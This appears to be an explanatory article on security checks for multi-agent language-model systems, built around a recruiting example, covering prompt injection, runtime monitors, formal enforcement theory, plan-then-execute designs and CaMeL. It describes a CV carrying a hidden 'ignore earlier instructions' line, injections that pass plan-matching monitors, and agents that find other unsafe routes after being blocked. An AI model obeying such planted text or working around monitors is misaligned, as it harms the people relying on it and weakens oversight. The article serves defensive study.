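# Security checks on multi-agent AI plans before execution and monitoring of agent coordination at runtime

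## Plans, agents and the points where security can fail

In a multi-agent AI system, several programs divide a task, and each uses a language model to decide what to do. One program might look up records while another sends messages, and a coordinating program hands out the work and collects the results. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes businesses that use such systems to schedule cloud operations, write and run code, and manage financial workflows. These programs act on real databases and accounts, so an error or manipulation in one program can spread to the others.

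There are two broad ways to guard against this. Static validation checks the plan before anything runs: who takes part, what each program may access, and who may message whom. Runtime monitoring watches messages and actions while the programs run, and reports or blocks whatever breaks the expected pattern.

### The parts of the system

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a structured request that names an operation and gives its parameters, and ordinary software then runs the operation. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the model reads its context (all the text it currently has as input) and proposes an action, the software executes the action, and the result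 is added to the context for the next round. Most of the security problems start because anything an agent reads, from any source, becomes part of the text it uses to choose its next step.

An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts. A sub-agent takes its instructions from an orchestrator or another agent. People usually set up sub-agents in advance. However, in joint guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced in May 2026 (CISA, 2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies note that some systems create sub-agents on their own for particular subtasks. In those systems, a list of participants made in advance can be out of date before the work ends.

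Agents communicate through messages, which may contain structured data or plain prose. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal AI agents in which the orchestrator hands over a task by describing it in natural language, and the sub-agent interprets that description according to its own standing instructions. The orchestrator receives only the result, not the intermediate reasoning. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, as intended, but it also creates a security weakness, because the orchestrator cannot tell from a normal-looking result whether the sub-agent did something strange to produce it.

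Delegation means passing a subtask from one agent to another, often with some authority to act. The trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run: messages, tool calls, results and errors. Anyone who wants to know afterwards what the sub-agent did has to read the trace.

### A running example

A recruiter types a request to summarise this week's applications for the analyst post and send the summary to Hannah, a colleague, on Slack. Three agents carry out the request.

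1. The orchestrator asks the database agent for the applications.
2. The database agent queries the applicant database.
3. The database agent returns the records, including CVs and cover letters.
4. The orchestrator writes a summary.
5. The orchestrator passes the summary to the notification agent, with Hannah as the recipient.
6. The notification agent sends it to her on Slack.

These six lines are an orchestration plan, a description of which agents do which steps, in what order, and with which tools and data. The same plan can be drawn as a workflow graph, with boxes for the agents and tools and arrows for the permitted transitions. Its permissions fit in a small table.

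| Agent | Tools | Permitted data | Permitted message partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | None of its own; it assigns work and writes the summary | The recruiter's request, the returned applications, the summary | Recruiter, database agent, notification agent |
| Database agent | Read-only query | Applications for the analyst post | Orchestrator |
| Notification agent | Slack direct message | The finished summary | Orchestrator, and Hannah as recipient |

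The database agent cannot change or delete a record, and the notification agent never receives a cover letter. Researchers draw similar boundaries when they build test environments. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), the orchestrator chooses sub-agents and assigns their work but cannot inspect or change the workspace directly, and the sub-agents can reach only the task material and tools assigned to them. Unlike the agents in many real systems, those in the example share no long-term memory. Nguyen and colleagues treat shared long-term memory as a separate source of risk.

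The source of the plan greatly affects what anyone can check. A programmer can set the plan in code. *Implement workflow orchestration security controls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of Step Functions, a service in which the developer writes the steps in a structured text file and the service enforces their order. The six steps above would fit in such a file, and a reviewer could read it before the first application arrived.

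A model can also write the plan at the start of each run. It turns the recruiter's sentence into the six steps, and a separate program carries them out. Nobody can review this plan a week ahead, but a program can check it after the model writes it and before the first step runs.

The loosest arrangement has no complete plan at any point. The orchestrator picks the next sub-agent after seeing what the last one returned, and AWS describes systems of this sort too. This is useful for open-ended tasks. If half the applications turn out to be in Portuguese, the orchestrator can call a translation agent that nobody had planned for. But the text of the cover letters can now influence which agents run, and the reviewer can inspect only the outer limits in the table because there is no full list of steps.

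A plan also has to be detailed enough for a person's approval to be a useful check. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an approval button labelled "Schedule follow-up emails" that hides five tool calls, including a query over 50,000 customer records. A language model drafted their list of threats and an expert reviewed it, so the example is a plausible case, not a reported incident.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

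Step 3 brings in text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a similar case. A system scores CVs for recruiters, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate only has to send in a CV and needs no access to the system.

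David C's title compares this attack to an older one, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent the older attack by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and the recruiter's request and the cover letters are both text. Developers can mark the letters as data and train the model to treat them that way, which makes attacks harder, but David C doubts that anyone will ever rule them out completely.

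*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an earlier version of this problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff let a compiler (a program that translates source code) write files in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

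The user had no right to touch the billing file, and the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, the compiler held some authority from the company and some from the user, and it had no way to state which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. To direct output to the billing file, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for it, which the user did not have.

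The orchestrator in the hiring example is in much the same position as the compiler. It works with the recruiter's authority while reading text from applicants, who have no rights over the company's database or its Slack. If an applicant plants a sentence that changes where the summary goes, that applicant has used the recruiter's rights. David C thinks the modern case is worse because a model is "inherently confusable", and that the realistic aim is to limit what a confused model can do. He recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this would stop the recruiter's task at step 5, because the orchestrator could not have anything sent on Slack after reading an applicant's letter. One way to avoid this is to fix the recipient before any agent opens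 a letter.

### What a check can assess before the run

A check made in advance has three things to assess.

One point where security can fail is trust in the participants. The notification agent should accept work only from the orchestrator, so it needs some proof of who is calling. AWS's *Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends that each agent verify the coordinator's identity before following an instruction, and warns against trusting agents simply because they are internal. In some systems, agents find each other through agent cards, short files in which an agent's operator lists its name, its skills and how callers must authenticate. Verification shows that a message came from the database agent but not that its content is safe, since a genuine database agent will still return a poisoned cover letter.

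The next check is on access to resources, where the limits have to sit outside the model. A post on the AWS Security Blog notes that a developer can tell a model to respect a boundary, but the model has no reliable way to enforce it. If the notification agent's Slack credentials work only for messages to Hannah, no text in a cover letter can let it message anyone else on Slack.

Delegation complicates the matter, because authority moves along with the work. Muruaga writes an agent's scope as $S = (R, A, D, X)$: the resources it may touch, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions that are forbidden. When agent $p_{i-1}$ delegates to agent $p_i$, the new scope is

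$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i),$$

where $\sqcap$ keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and adds the two lists of forbidden combinations together. Suppose the database agent's role covers applications and payroll, while the orchestrator, acting for the recruiter, has access to applications and interview calendars. The database agent then gets applications alone. The rule has a consequence that is easy to miss. A sub-agent can never hold more than the agent above it, so the orchestrator must hold the right to send Slack messages in order to pass it on, even though the table gives it no Slack tool.

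Some combinations of permissions are forbidden because permissions that are harmless individually can be harmful together. An agent that may read confidential files and send external email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Splitting the two permissions between agents does not remove the problem. In the hiring example, no single agent can both query the database and post to Slack, but the three together can, which is what the recruiter wants. Banning any sending after reading would therefore block the legitimate task. A narrower rule could ban only reading applications and then sending outside the company, but it works only if the designers have defined internal and external sending as separate actions.

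The last item is the communication pattern, meaning which agents may message which others. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* recommends sorting agents into zones by risk and allowing messages between zones only along documented paths. In the example, no arrow connects the database agent and the notification agent. If someone adds one, raw applications can reach Slack without being summarized first, and a reviewer can see this from the graph without running anything.

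### What a monitor could look for

Once the run begins, a monitor can compare the trace with the plan. Four departures would be worth an alarm in the hiring example:

- a new recipient: the Slack call names somebody other than Hannah;
- an unexpected tool call: the database agent tries to query payroll;
- a new channel: the database agent messages the notification agent directly;
- a repeated loop: the orchestrator requests the same applications forty times.

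A single event is enough to establish any of the first three if the plan is specific. The loop is harder to establish because two identical requests may be an ordinary retry, so someone has to decide how many are too many. AWS's *Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends first measuring normal operation (message rates, response times and errors for each pair of agents), then raising an alarm on statistical deviations from that baseline. AWS warns that teams without a baseline get either too many false alarms or missed detections, but it gives no rate for either. A run of refused requests may also be the earliest sign of an injection attack, since David C expects attackers to need several tries before one works.

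Tests of both kinds of defence often report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If testers plant instructions in 200 cover letters and 30 of them cause the system to send the summary to the wrong person, the rate is 15%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags or blocks. If a monitor stops 20 out of 1,000 harmless runs, the rate is 2%. (These figures are illustrative.) The two rates need to be read together, because a check that blocks every run has an attack success rate of zero but a false positive rate of 100%. Even with a false positive rate of 2%, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. A company with 1,000 harmless runs and one attack a day would get about 20 false alarms for each real one, even if its monitor caught every attack.

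Attack success rates also depend on what testers count as an attempt. Some testers plant text and check whether the model obeys it. Muruaga instead inserts the harmful tool call directly, as though the model had already obeyed, which tests the barriers around the model but not the model's own resistance. Success rates from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

### Which faults show in the plan, and which only in the run

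The choice between checking a plan beforehand and monitoring the run depends on when a fault first becomes visible. Some faults are visible in the plan, such as a notification agent that may write to any address, a database agent with permission to delete, or an arrow in the graph that should not be there. Others arise only during the run. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, point out that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, depending on the text it takes in. The permission is the same in both cases, so a table drawn up in advance would not show the difference.

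A fault can also escape both the check before execution and the monitoring at runtime. Suppose the hidden line in a CV is only an instruction to describe the candidate in glowing terms, which requires no new recipient or extra tool. The orchestrator writes the description at step 4, the notification agent sends it to Hannah at step 6, and the whole trace matches the plan.

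## What can be decided before a run and what needs a monitor

The glowing summary in the hiring example gets through because the plan allows every event in its trace. More detail in the plan would not help much, since nobody can write down in advance what an honest summary of these applicants looks like. Long before language-model agents existed, computer scientists studied which rules a monitor can enforce and which a check can settle before a program starts. They proved theorems about ordinary programs and office workflows. Applying these theorems to agents requires checking that their assumptions still hold.

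### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered a monitor that observes each step of a running system and stops the system when the next step would break a rule. The monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the system will do later or would have done with different input. The definition excludes tools that analyse the program's text, such as compilers and theorem provers.

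For such a monitor to enforce a rule, the rule must come down to a test $\hat P$ that each run passes or fails on its own, without reference to other runs. The test must also meet two conditions:

$$\neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma : \neg\hat P(\tau\sigma) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i : \neg\hat P(\sigma[..i])$$

Here $\tau$ is a finite run, $\tau\sigma$ is the same run continued, and $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$. The condition on the left means that once a run has broken the rule, no continuation can fix it. The condition on the right means that every run that breaks the rule does so at a specific step. Such rules are called safety properties, a technical term that roughly means "nothing bad has happened yet".

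Schneider's standard example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The narrower rule for the hiring example, which bans external messages once an agent has read private data, has the same form. A security automaton, which is a set of states with arrows for the permitted events, can express it with two states:

```
                    reads private data
  NOTHING READ  ------------------------>  PRIVATE DATA READ
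  (stays here on any                       (stays here on any
   other event, even                        event except an
   an external send)                        external send)
```

The monitor moves through this diagram as the run proceeds. When the database agent fetches the applications, the state changes to "private data read". The Slack message to Hannah is internal, so the monitor allows it. If a line in a cover letter leads the orchestrator to have a CV emailed to an outside address, the monitor stops the run because the diagram has no arrow for that event from this state. However long the run lasts, the monitor only has to store whether any agent has read private data. It has to cover all the agents together, since a monitor attached only to the notification agent would still be in the "nothing read" state.

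Some reasonable demands, such as "Hannah eventually gets her summary", are not safety properties. Any unfinished run might still deliver the summary, so there is no step at which the run has definitely failed. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can keep the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but the seller can still stop before providing the service.

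Adding a deadline is of limited help. "Within ten minutes" is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because halting the program does not stop the ten minutes from running out. A monitor can enforce "within ten steps", but only by halting the run before the eleventh step, which still leaves Hannah without a summary.

Monitors of the type Schneider describes also cannot enforce rules about influence, even with a perfect record of events. Whether information flowed from one place to another depends on what would have happened in other runs. To establish that the hidden line in the CV led to the glowing summary, someone would have to compare that run with one without the line, and a trace records only one run.

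Designers can replace the rule they want with a stricter one that is a safety property. The two-state automaton is one example. The company wants to keep applicants' data from leaking, but the automaton bans every external message after a private read, including a harmless note to an applicant confirming receipt. Schneider points out that a stricter rule can forbid acceptable runs, and that the strictest possible rule forbids every run.

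The proof also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant event, can stop the system, and is safe from tampering by the system. For agents, the first assumption seems the weakest. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent can send data out by email, by fetching a web address that contains the data, or by adding an outside guest to a calendar entry. If "external send" in the automaton covers only the email tool, the monitor will miss the other two even though it follows the automaton correctly.

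### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two alternatives. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs. Program rewriting changes the program before it runs so that it cannot break the rule but otherwise behaves as before.

Static analysis can decide, for example, whether a program satisfies the rule "the program terminates within 100 steps". A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so an analyser can test every possible input of that length. This would be extremely slow, but it would always produce an answer. No analyser can decide the rule "the program eventually terminates" for every program, because of the halting problem. An analyser can still enforce that rule conservatively by accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps,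 but it will then reject programs that terminate later.

One example of a rule suited to monitoring is "the program never writes to the boot sector", the part of a disk from which a computer starts. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program obeys this rule is as hard as the halting problem. Enforcing it with a monitor is easier, since the monitor only has to block the write when it is about to happen.

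The six-step hiring plan is a short list, not an arbitrary program, so anyone can read it and see that no step deletes a record. Static validation becomes practical when designers restrict what a plan can express, and tools that test rules about the order of steps on a workflow graph depend on that restriction. A system loses this advantage if its orchestrator picks each step as it goes.

Rewriting a program can enforce some rules about what may influence it that a monitor cannot. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory containing a file whose existence must stay secret, so an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor cannot enforce this because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing leaves the file out, which avoids having to work out whether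 the program would have reacted to it.

A rough equivalent for agents is to have ordinary software delete data before the orchestrator receives any text. If the company does not want applicants' dates of birth to affect the summary, it can remove them from the records this way, although graduation years would still give a good hint of age. This does not work for the hidden line, because no software can reliably identify which sentences in a cover letter a model will treat as an instruction.

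In the theory, a monitor can enforce every rule that static analysis can, by running the same analysis when the program loads. Hamlen and colleagues still give practical reasons to use static analysis. A static check does not slow the program down, and it finds the problem before there is half-finished work to undo, whereas a monitor may detect it very late and only on some runs. The theoretical comparison also assumes that both mechanisms have the same information, which is often untrue in real systems. A reviewer of the hiring plan can inspect branches that no run has yet taken, while the monitor has access to the name that the orchestrator actually put in the recipient field.

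The 2006 paper also corrects the one from 2000. Some rules satisfy Schneider's conditions, yet a monitor detects violations too late to prevent the harm. Suppose a program declares that it has finished with a shared resource, the system gives the resource to another program, and the first program then uses it again. The monitor can flag that use, but by then both programs have the resource, and if the system cannot take it back, it is too late to prevent the harm. Agents that hand over a shared document could have the same problem. Hamlen and colleagues therefore say that a monitor enforces a rule only if it can intervene before the forbidden event without itself breaking the rule.

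In the usual design of agents, the language model only writes a request and other software carries it out. A monitor placed between the two receives each request before it takes effect, so it can intervene without predicting the action from the model's parameters, which nobody can do.

### Assigning agents to steps

A plan can respect every permission and still be impossible to finish. The usual cause is separation of duty, a rule that two steps must go to different people, so that fraud requires at least two people to collude. In *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, Wang and Li (2007) studied the workflow satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether steps can be assigned so that everyone is permitted to perform the steps they are given and every rule linking the steps is met. They had human users in mind, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the users being human.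 In one of their examples, a university grant proposal, four different people must prepare the proposal, draw up the budget and carry out two reviews, and the account manager who did one of the reviews must also submit the proposal.

In a two-step task, for example, either agent A or agent B may write the draft, only B may approve it, and the drafter and the approver must be different agents.

| Draft | Approval | Outcome |
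|---|---|---|
| A | B | Satisfies every rule |
| B | B | Breaks the rule that the two must differ |
| B | A | A has no permission to approve |

The task can be completed only if A writes the draft. Suppose the orchestrator gives the draft to B, perhaps because B is idle. B has permission to draft, so this breaks no rule. A monitor that enforces "nobody approves their own draft" allows B to write it and then correctly blocks B from approving it. The run is then stuck, because no other agent can approve the draft. To avoid this, the software has to check before each assignment whether it would leave someone able to do every remaining step. This repeats the static check of the whole plan during the run, with some assignments already fixed.

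It is easy to tell whether users can be assigned to every step without breaking a rule when there are only two steps. In general the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed assignment can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Wang and Li show that the problem is this hard even when the only rules linking steps are of the form "these two steps need different users". Their proof uses map colouring, treating steps as regions and users as colours, and requiring neighbouring regions to differ. Jason Crampton, who had earlier proposed a similar model of workflows, had published an algorithm that was supposed to solve the problem quickly. Wang and Li's result exposed an error in the algorithm, which Crampton confirmed.

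In practice the problem is often much easier, because most workflows have few steps. Let $k$ be the number of steps and $n$ the size of the whole input. When the rules only require that steps have different users, Wang and Li give an algorithm that takes time proportional to at most $k^{k+1}n$. If at least $k$ users may perform a step, the software can leave that step until last, since the other steps occupy at most $k-1$ users and someone must be free. Only the steps with fewer than $k$ candidates need a search, and those have at most $k^k$ combinations. For five steps and 200 users, there are 320 billion possible assignments, but the search covers at most $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations.

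The problem remains manageable in this sense if some rules also require two steps to have the same user. It probably does not if designers can add any relation they like between users, such as "is not a relative of" (this harder case is called W[1]-hard). Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, note that the problem also remains manageable with all "user-independent" rules, which depend on which steps share a user and not on who that user is. They use general-purpose solvers instead of writing a special algorithm.

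This reassurance depends on having few steps and many users, but agent systems can easily have many steps and few agents. For example, three agents might share forty steps. That is close to the map-colouring case, which Wang and Li set aside as rare in offices. A modern solver would probably cope with forty steps, but the guarantee that relies on a small number of steps would no longer offer much assurance.

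An orchestrator could get around a shortage of agents by creating more, but this may defeat the purpose of separation of duty. Wang and Li observe that the rule protects less when the two users are close relatives, because they are more likely to collude. Two agents that run the same model and read the same poisoned document may be in a similar position, since one hidden instruction might well compromise both, even though they are mathematically distinct.

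Wang and Li also asked what happens when some users are absent. An agent could be absent because it crashed or because a monitor cut it off. With only A and B, the drafting task can't be finished if either is lost. If a third agent, C, may approve but not draft, any two of the three can finish when the other is missing from the start. They can also finish if one agent disappears partway through and stays away, provided the orchestrator gives the draft to A whenever A is available. But the task can still get stuck if A is briefly unavailable, B writes the draft, and then A returns and C drops out. B cannot approve its own draft and A has no permission to approve, even though only one agent was ever missing at a time. Wang and Li prove that checking for this in general is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably even harder than finding an assignment. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE,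 a class that includes all the NP-complete problems and, most computer scientists believe, harder ones as well.

### Giving each agent its part of a protocol

Permissions and assignments don't specify the order in which agents communicate, but multiparty session types can. A designer writes one description of the whole conversation, called the global type, which fixes who sends what to whom and in which order. A mechanical procedure called projection then produces a local type for each participant, containing only the messages that participant sends or receives.

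*Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types* (Bocchi, Chen and colleagues, 2013) uses a cash machine as its example. A client sends login details to an authenticator, which tells both the payment server and the client whether the login succeeded. If it did, the server sends the balance $x_b$, and the client may deposit money, quit, or withdraw an amount $x_p$ as long as $x_p > 0$ and $x_b - x_p \ge 0$. After a deposit or withdrawal, the server sends the balance again and the client chooses again. The client's local type leaves out the message from the authenticator to the server because the client neither sends nor receives it.

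For the hiring example, the messages between agents would look like this, with the condition on the recipient in brackets:

1. Orchestrator to database agent: *Request*(post)
2. Database agent to orchestrator: *Applications*(records)
3. Orchestrator to notification agent: *Summary*(text, recipient) [recipient = Hannah]

The notification agent's local type is just the third line, written from the receiver's side, so a monitor for this agent needs no information about databases.

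If a participant's source code is available and in a suitable language, a tool can check statically that it follows its local type. Otherwise, a monitor can check its messages at runtime and block any that do not fit. Bocchi and colleagues prove that a system can mix the two methods. If every participant follows its local type, the whole system follows the global type, and no central monitor has to watch everything. They also prove that the monitors do not change the behaviour of participants that already follow the protocol, so the false positive rate is zero, provided the designer specified the protocol that people actually need.

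A global type cannot require C to wait until A has messaged B before messaging D, because C cannot tell whether A has done so. If a message carries a condition, both its sender and its receiver must know the values in that condition. The cash machine protocol meets this requirement because the server has just sent the client the balance.

Later work is closer to the situation with agents. *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols* (van den Heuvel, 2023) generates monitors for components whose exact specification is unknown, and proves similar guarantees for them. A language model is such a component. Larsen, Scalas and colleagues run monitors on network hardware such as programmable switches, so that invalid messages from faulty or malicious code do not reach other machines. This fits Schneider's demand that the system be unable to tamper with its monitor, since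 taking over the machine that runs an agent does not give an attacker control of the switch.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Free text is the biggest obstacle. In the protocol above, the body of the summary has the type "string", so any text passes. Bocchi and colleagues allow only conditions built from comparisons and simple arithmetic, which work well for a bank balance. These conditions can test whether the recipient is Hannah, but not whether the text is fair to the candidates. A proof that every agent followed the protocol therefore does not prove that the group is secure. Designers can narrow this gap by replacing prose with fields, such as a score from 1 to 5 for each applicant, but a hidden instruction can still raise a score to 5.

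Someone also has to turn the company's wishes into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that language models do this poorly. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Most such translations are grammatically valid, so the mistakes are easy to miss, and a checker will then prove that a plan obeys a rule nobody intended. These figures are for one formal language, and a rule as short as "only Hannah may receive the summary" is surely easier to translate correctly than a whole planning problem. Still, a person should read the formal rule before anyone relies on it.

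Protocols can accommodate some changes to a plan during a run. In *Practical interruptible conversations*, Hu, Neykova and colleagues extend a protocol language to describe interruptions, and they check the resulting conversations at runtime in Python. In the theory of Bocchi and colleagues, participants can join a conversation while the system is running, so a newly created sub-agent could take over a role that the designer has already described. A sub-agent with an entirely new role has no local type, so someone would have to write a new protocol for it.

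A check of a revised plan also has to account for what has already happened in the run. Suppose the orchestrator replans after B has written the draft and some agent has read private data. A checker that treats the run as starting afresh may accept a new plan in which B approves the draft or an agent emails an outside consultant. To catch these violations, the checker needs the list of completed assignments and the current state of the automaton.

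The number of possible runs grows exponentially with length. If a model chooses among five tool calls at each step, there are about 10 million possible sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. A checker can avoid going through them one by one if many sequences lead to the same situation. With a workflow graph of twenty nodes and the two-state automaton, there are at most forty combinations of node and state, however long the run is. But an agent's context grows with every step, and its next choice may depend on any of that text, so two runs are almost never in the same situation. The checker has to ignore the text to keep the number of cases down, and then it must allow for every choice the model might make.

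Dantas and colleagues' survey of current systems is consistent with this. They find runtime monitoring the most mature approach and cite one study in which it cut unsafe actions by a household agent by 65.37%, but they say its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They list safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. The limit comes from the rules people have managed to write and from what happens after a monitor blocks something. Schneider's theorem does not impose it, since the two-state automaton works on a run of any length.

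In one study in the survey, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions with tools. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes after being blocked. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". Similarly, in the drafting task, blocking the approval did not restore a valid assignment. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because they come from a single study and the survey gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims.

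## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

In the hiring example, fixing the recipient before any agent opens a cover letter protects one detail of the task. The plan-then-execute pattern fixes every step in advance. A planner model writes the full list of steps from the recruiter's request before a second component, the executor, starts calling tools. The list is therefore complete before any model reads a hidden line in a CV.

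Agents that follow the ReAct pattern choose each step as they go. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) points out that such an agent can pick up new instructions after every tool call. A fixed plan gives a run control-flow integrity, meaning the run follows only paths set by trusted instructions, whatever the untrusted data contains, but it does not protect the data itself. If the plan is to download a company report from a website and email a summary to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the website cannot add a step but can still get a phishing link into the email.

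When a plan names the tool for each step, the software can also limit the executor to that tool during the step. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan that calculates a total cost and then emails the result. The executor has no email tool during the calculation, so nothing it reads then can make it send an email. CrewAI, a framework for building multi-agent systems, lets a developer list tools for an agent and for a single task, and the task's list takes precedence. If a task has no tool list, the agent gets every tool on its own list, so a check before the run should look for such tasks.

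The planner's input includes descriptions of the available tools, and these may come from outside suppliers. According to *SPA* (2026), a system called ACE deals with this by hiding the installed tools from the planner. The planner specifies only the abilities it needs, such as sending a message. A separate stage then matches each ability to an installed tool, and ACE verifies the resulting plan before running it.

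### Changing the plan during a run

Some tasks cannot be fully planned before they start. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs software by applying a patch and rerunning the tests. Each patch changes the next failure, so nobody can list the repairs in advance.

Letting the planner revise the plan during a run can expose the planner to untrusted text. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a loop in which a replanning step reviews the results so far and calls the planner again if something has gone wrong. They present this mainly as a way to improve reliability. But if those results include text from a cover letter, the planner reads a stranger's words, and the run loses the protection of the fixed plan.

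There are several partial solutions. The f-secure system, also described in *SPA*, writes its plan a few steps at a time but never shows the planner an untrusted result. However, it does not check every argument of every tool call, so untrusted data can still affect how the executor carries out a step. *ActGuard* (2026) does not require a full plan. Before the agent sees the result of each action, it predicts which tools would be plausible next, and an audit compares its next choice with that prediction. The prediction covers only one step and may already reflect an instruction the agent read earlier.

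*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that permanently removing the tools an injection could use, starting at the first untrusted read, is enough to stop attacks in which each injection makes one call on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof-checking program Isabelle has verified the proof. The guarantee does not cover an untrusted planner, and a planner that has read tool results seems to be one.

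A more modest approach lets the steps change but not the limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. In the hiring example, a revised plan could add a translation step for the Portuguese applications but not a new recipient.

### Whether people notice a bad plan

A person can approve a plan written in advance. In high-risk fields such as medicine and finance, Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an expert validate the whole plan before anything runs. They base this partly on an experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), but its results are not encouraging.

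In the experiment, 248 participants recruited online worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. An agent running GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the six plans, three of which had faults. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest could not. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome.

Among participants who could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted each faulty plan, depending on the plan and the group, and 81% to 97% trusted each correct plan. Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and trust in it was only 0.056.

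One faulty plan put the user's two currency transactions into a single step. The software carried out only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Every run of that plan failed when participants could not edit it, and only 10% to 13% succeeded when they could. Editing also damaged correct plans. In an alarm-setting task, the success rates were 95% and 89% in the two groups that could not edit the plan, but 75% and 82% in the two groups that could.

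Del Rosario and colleagues conclude that people should review the plan before execution, but participants who edited the plans at that stage were no better at judging them than the other participants. An expert might do better. The participants were not security reviewers, and the plans contained ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, so the study does not show how often a trained person would miss an extra recipient in a six-line plan.

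The questions reviewers are asked may affect how much they over-rely on an AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. One group first had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, another had to say how the outcome would differ if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, while combining the two exercises seemed not to help and may have done harm. Participants found the question about a changed step more helpful, so reviewers' preferences may be a poor guide to which exercise to use.

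The volume of approvals is also a problem. Fatigue and lack of time affected how closely the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* watched their agents. A recruiter who has to approve the same six steps every morning will probably stop reading them.

### How CaMeL carries out a plan

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a computer program and leaves its enforcement to software. It uses two language models. The privileged model plans but never sees untrusted data, and the quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. If a single CaMeL agent handled the whole hiring task, the run would go like this:

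1. The privileged model reads the recruiter's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in Python. The program fetches the applications, has them summarised and sends the summary to Hannah.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the applications in a variable that the privileged model cannot see.
3. The interpreter passes the applications to the quarantined model, which returns a summary.
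4. The interpreter records that the summary came from the applications.
5. Before the Slack call, the interpreter checks the company's policy against the call's arguments and their origins. If the policy allows this data to go to Hannah, it makes the call.

A hidden instruction can distort the summary in step 3, but the program contains no line that would send it anywhere else.

The check in step 5 is finer than a network restriction that allows or forbids all email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that once email is allowed, an injected instruction can leak data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL can allow one email and refuse another based on where their contents came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection.

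CaMeL needs more preparation than an ordinary agent because the privileged model has to write code that handles each result before any result exists, so the tool descriptions must state the exact format in advance. The program is also hard to analyse before it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that CaMeL's restricted form of Python keeps features, such as variables whose types can change, that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. The paper proposes a special-purpose language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

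### When a summary becomes an instruction

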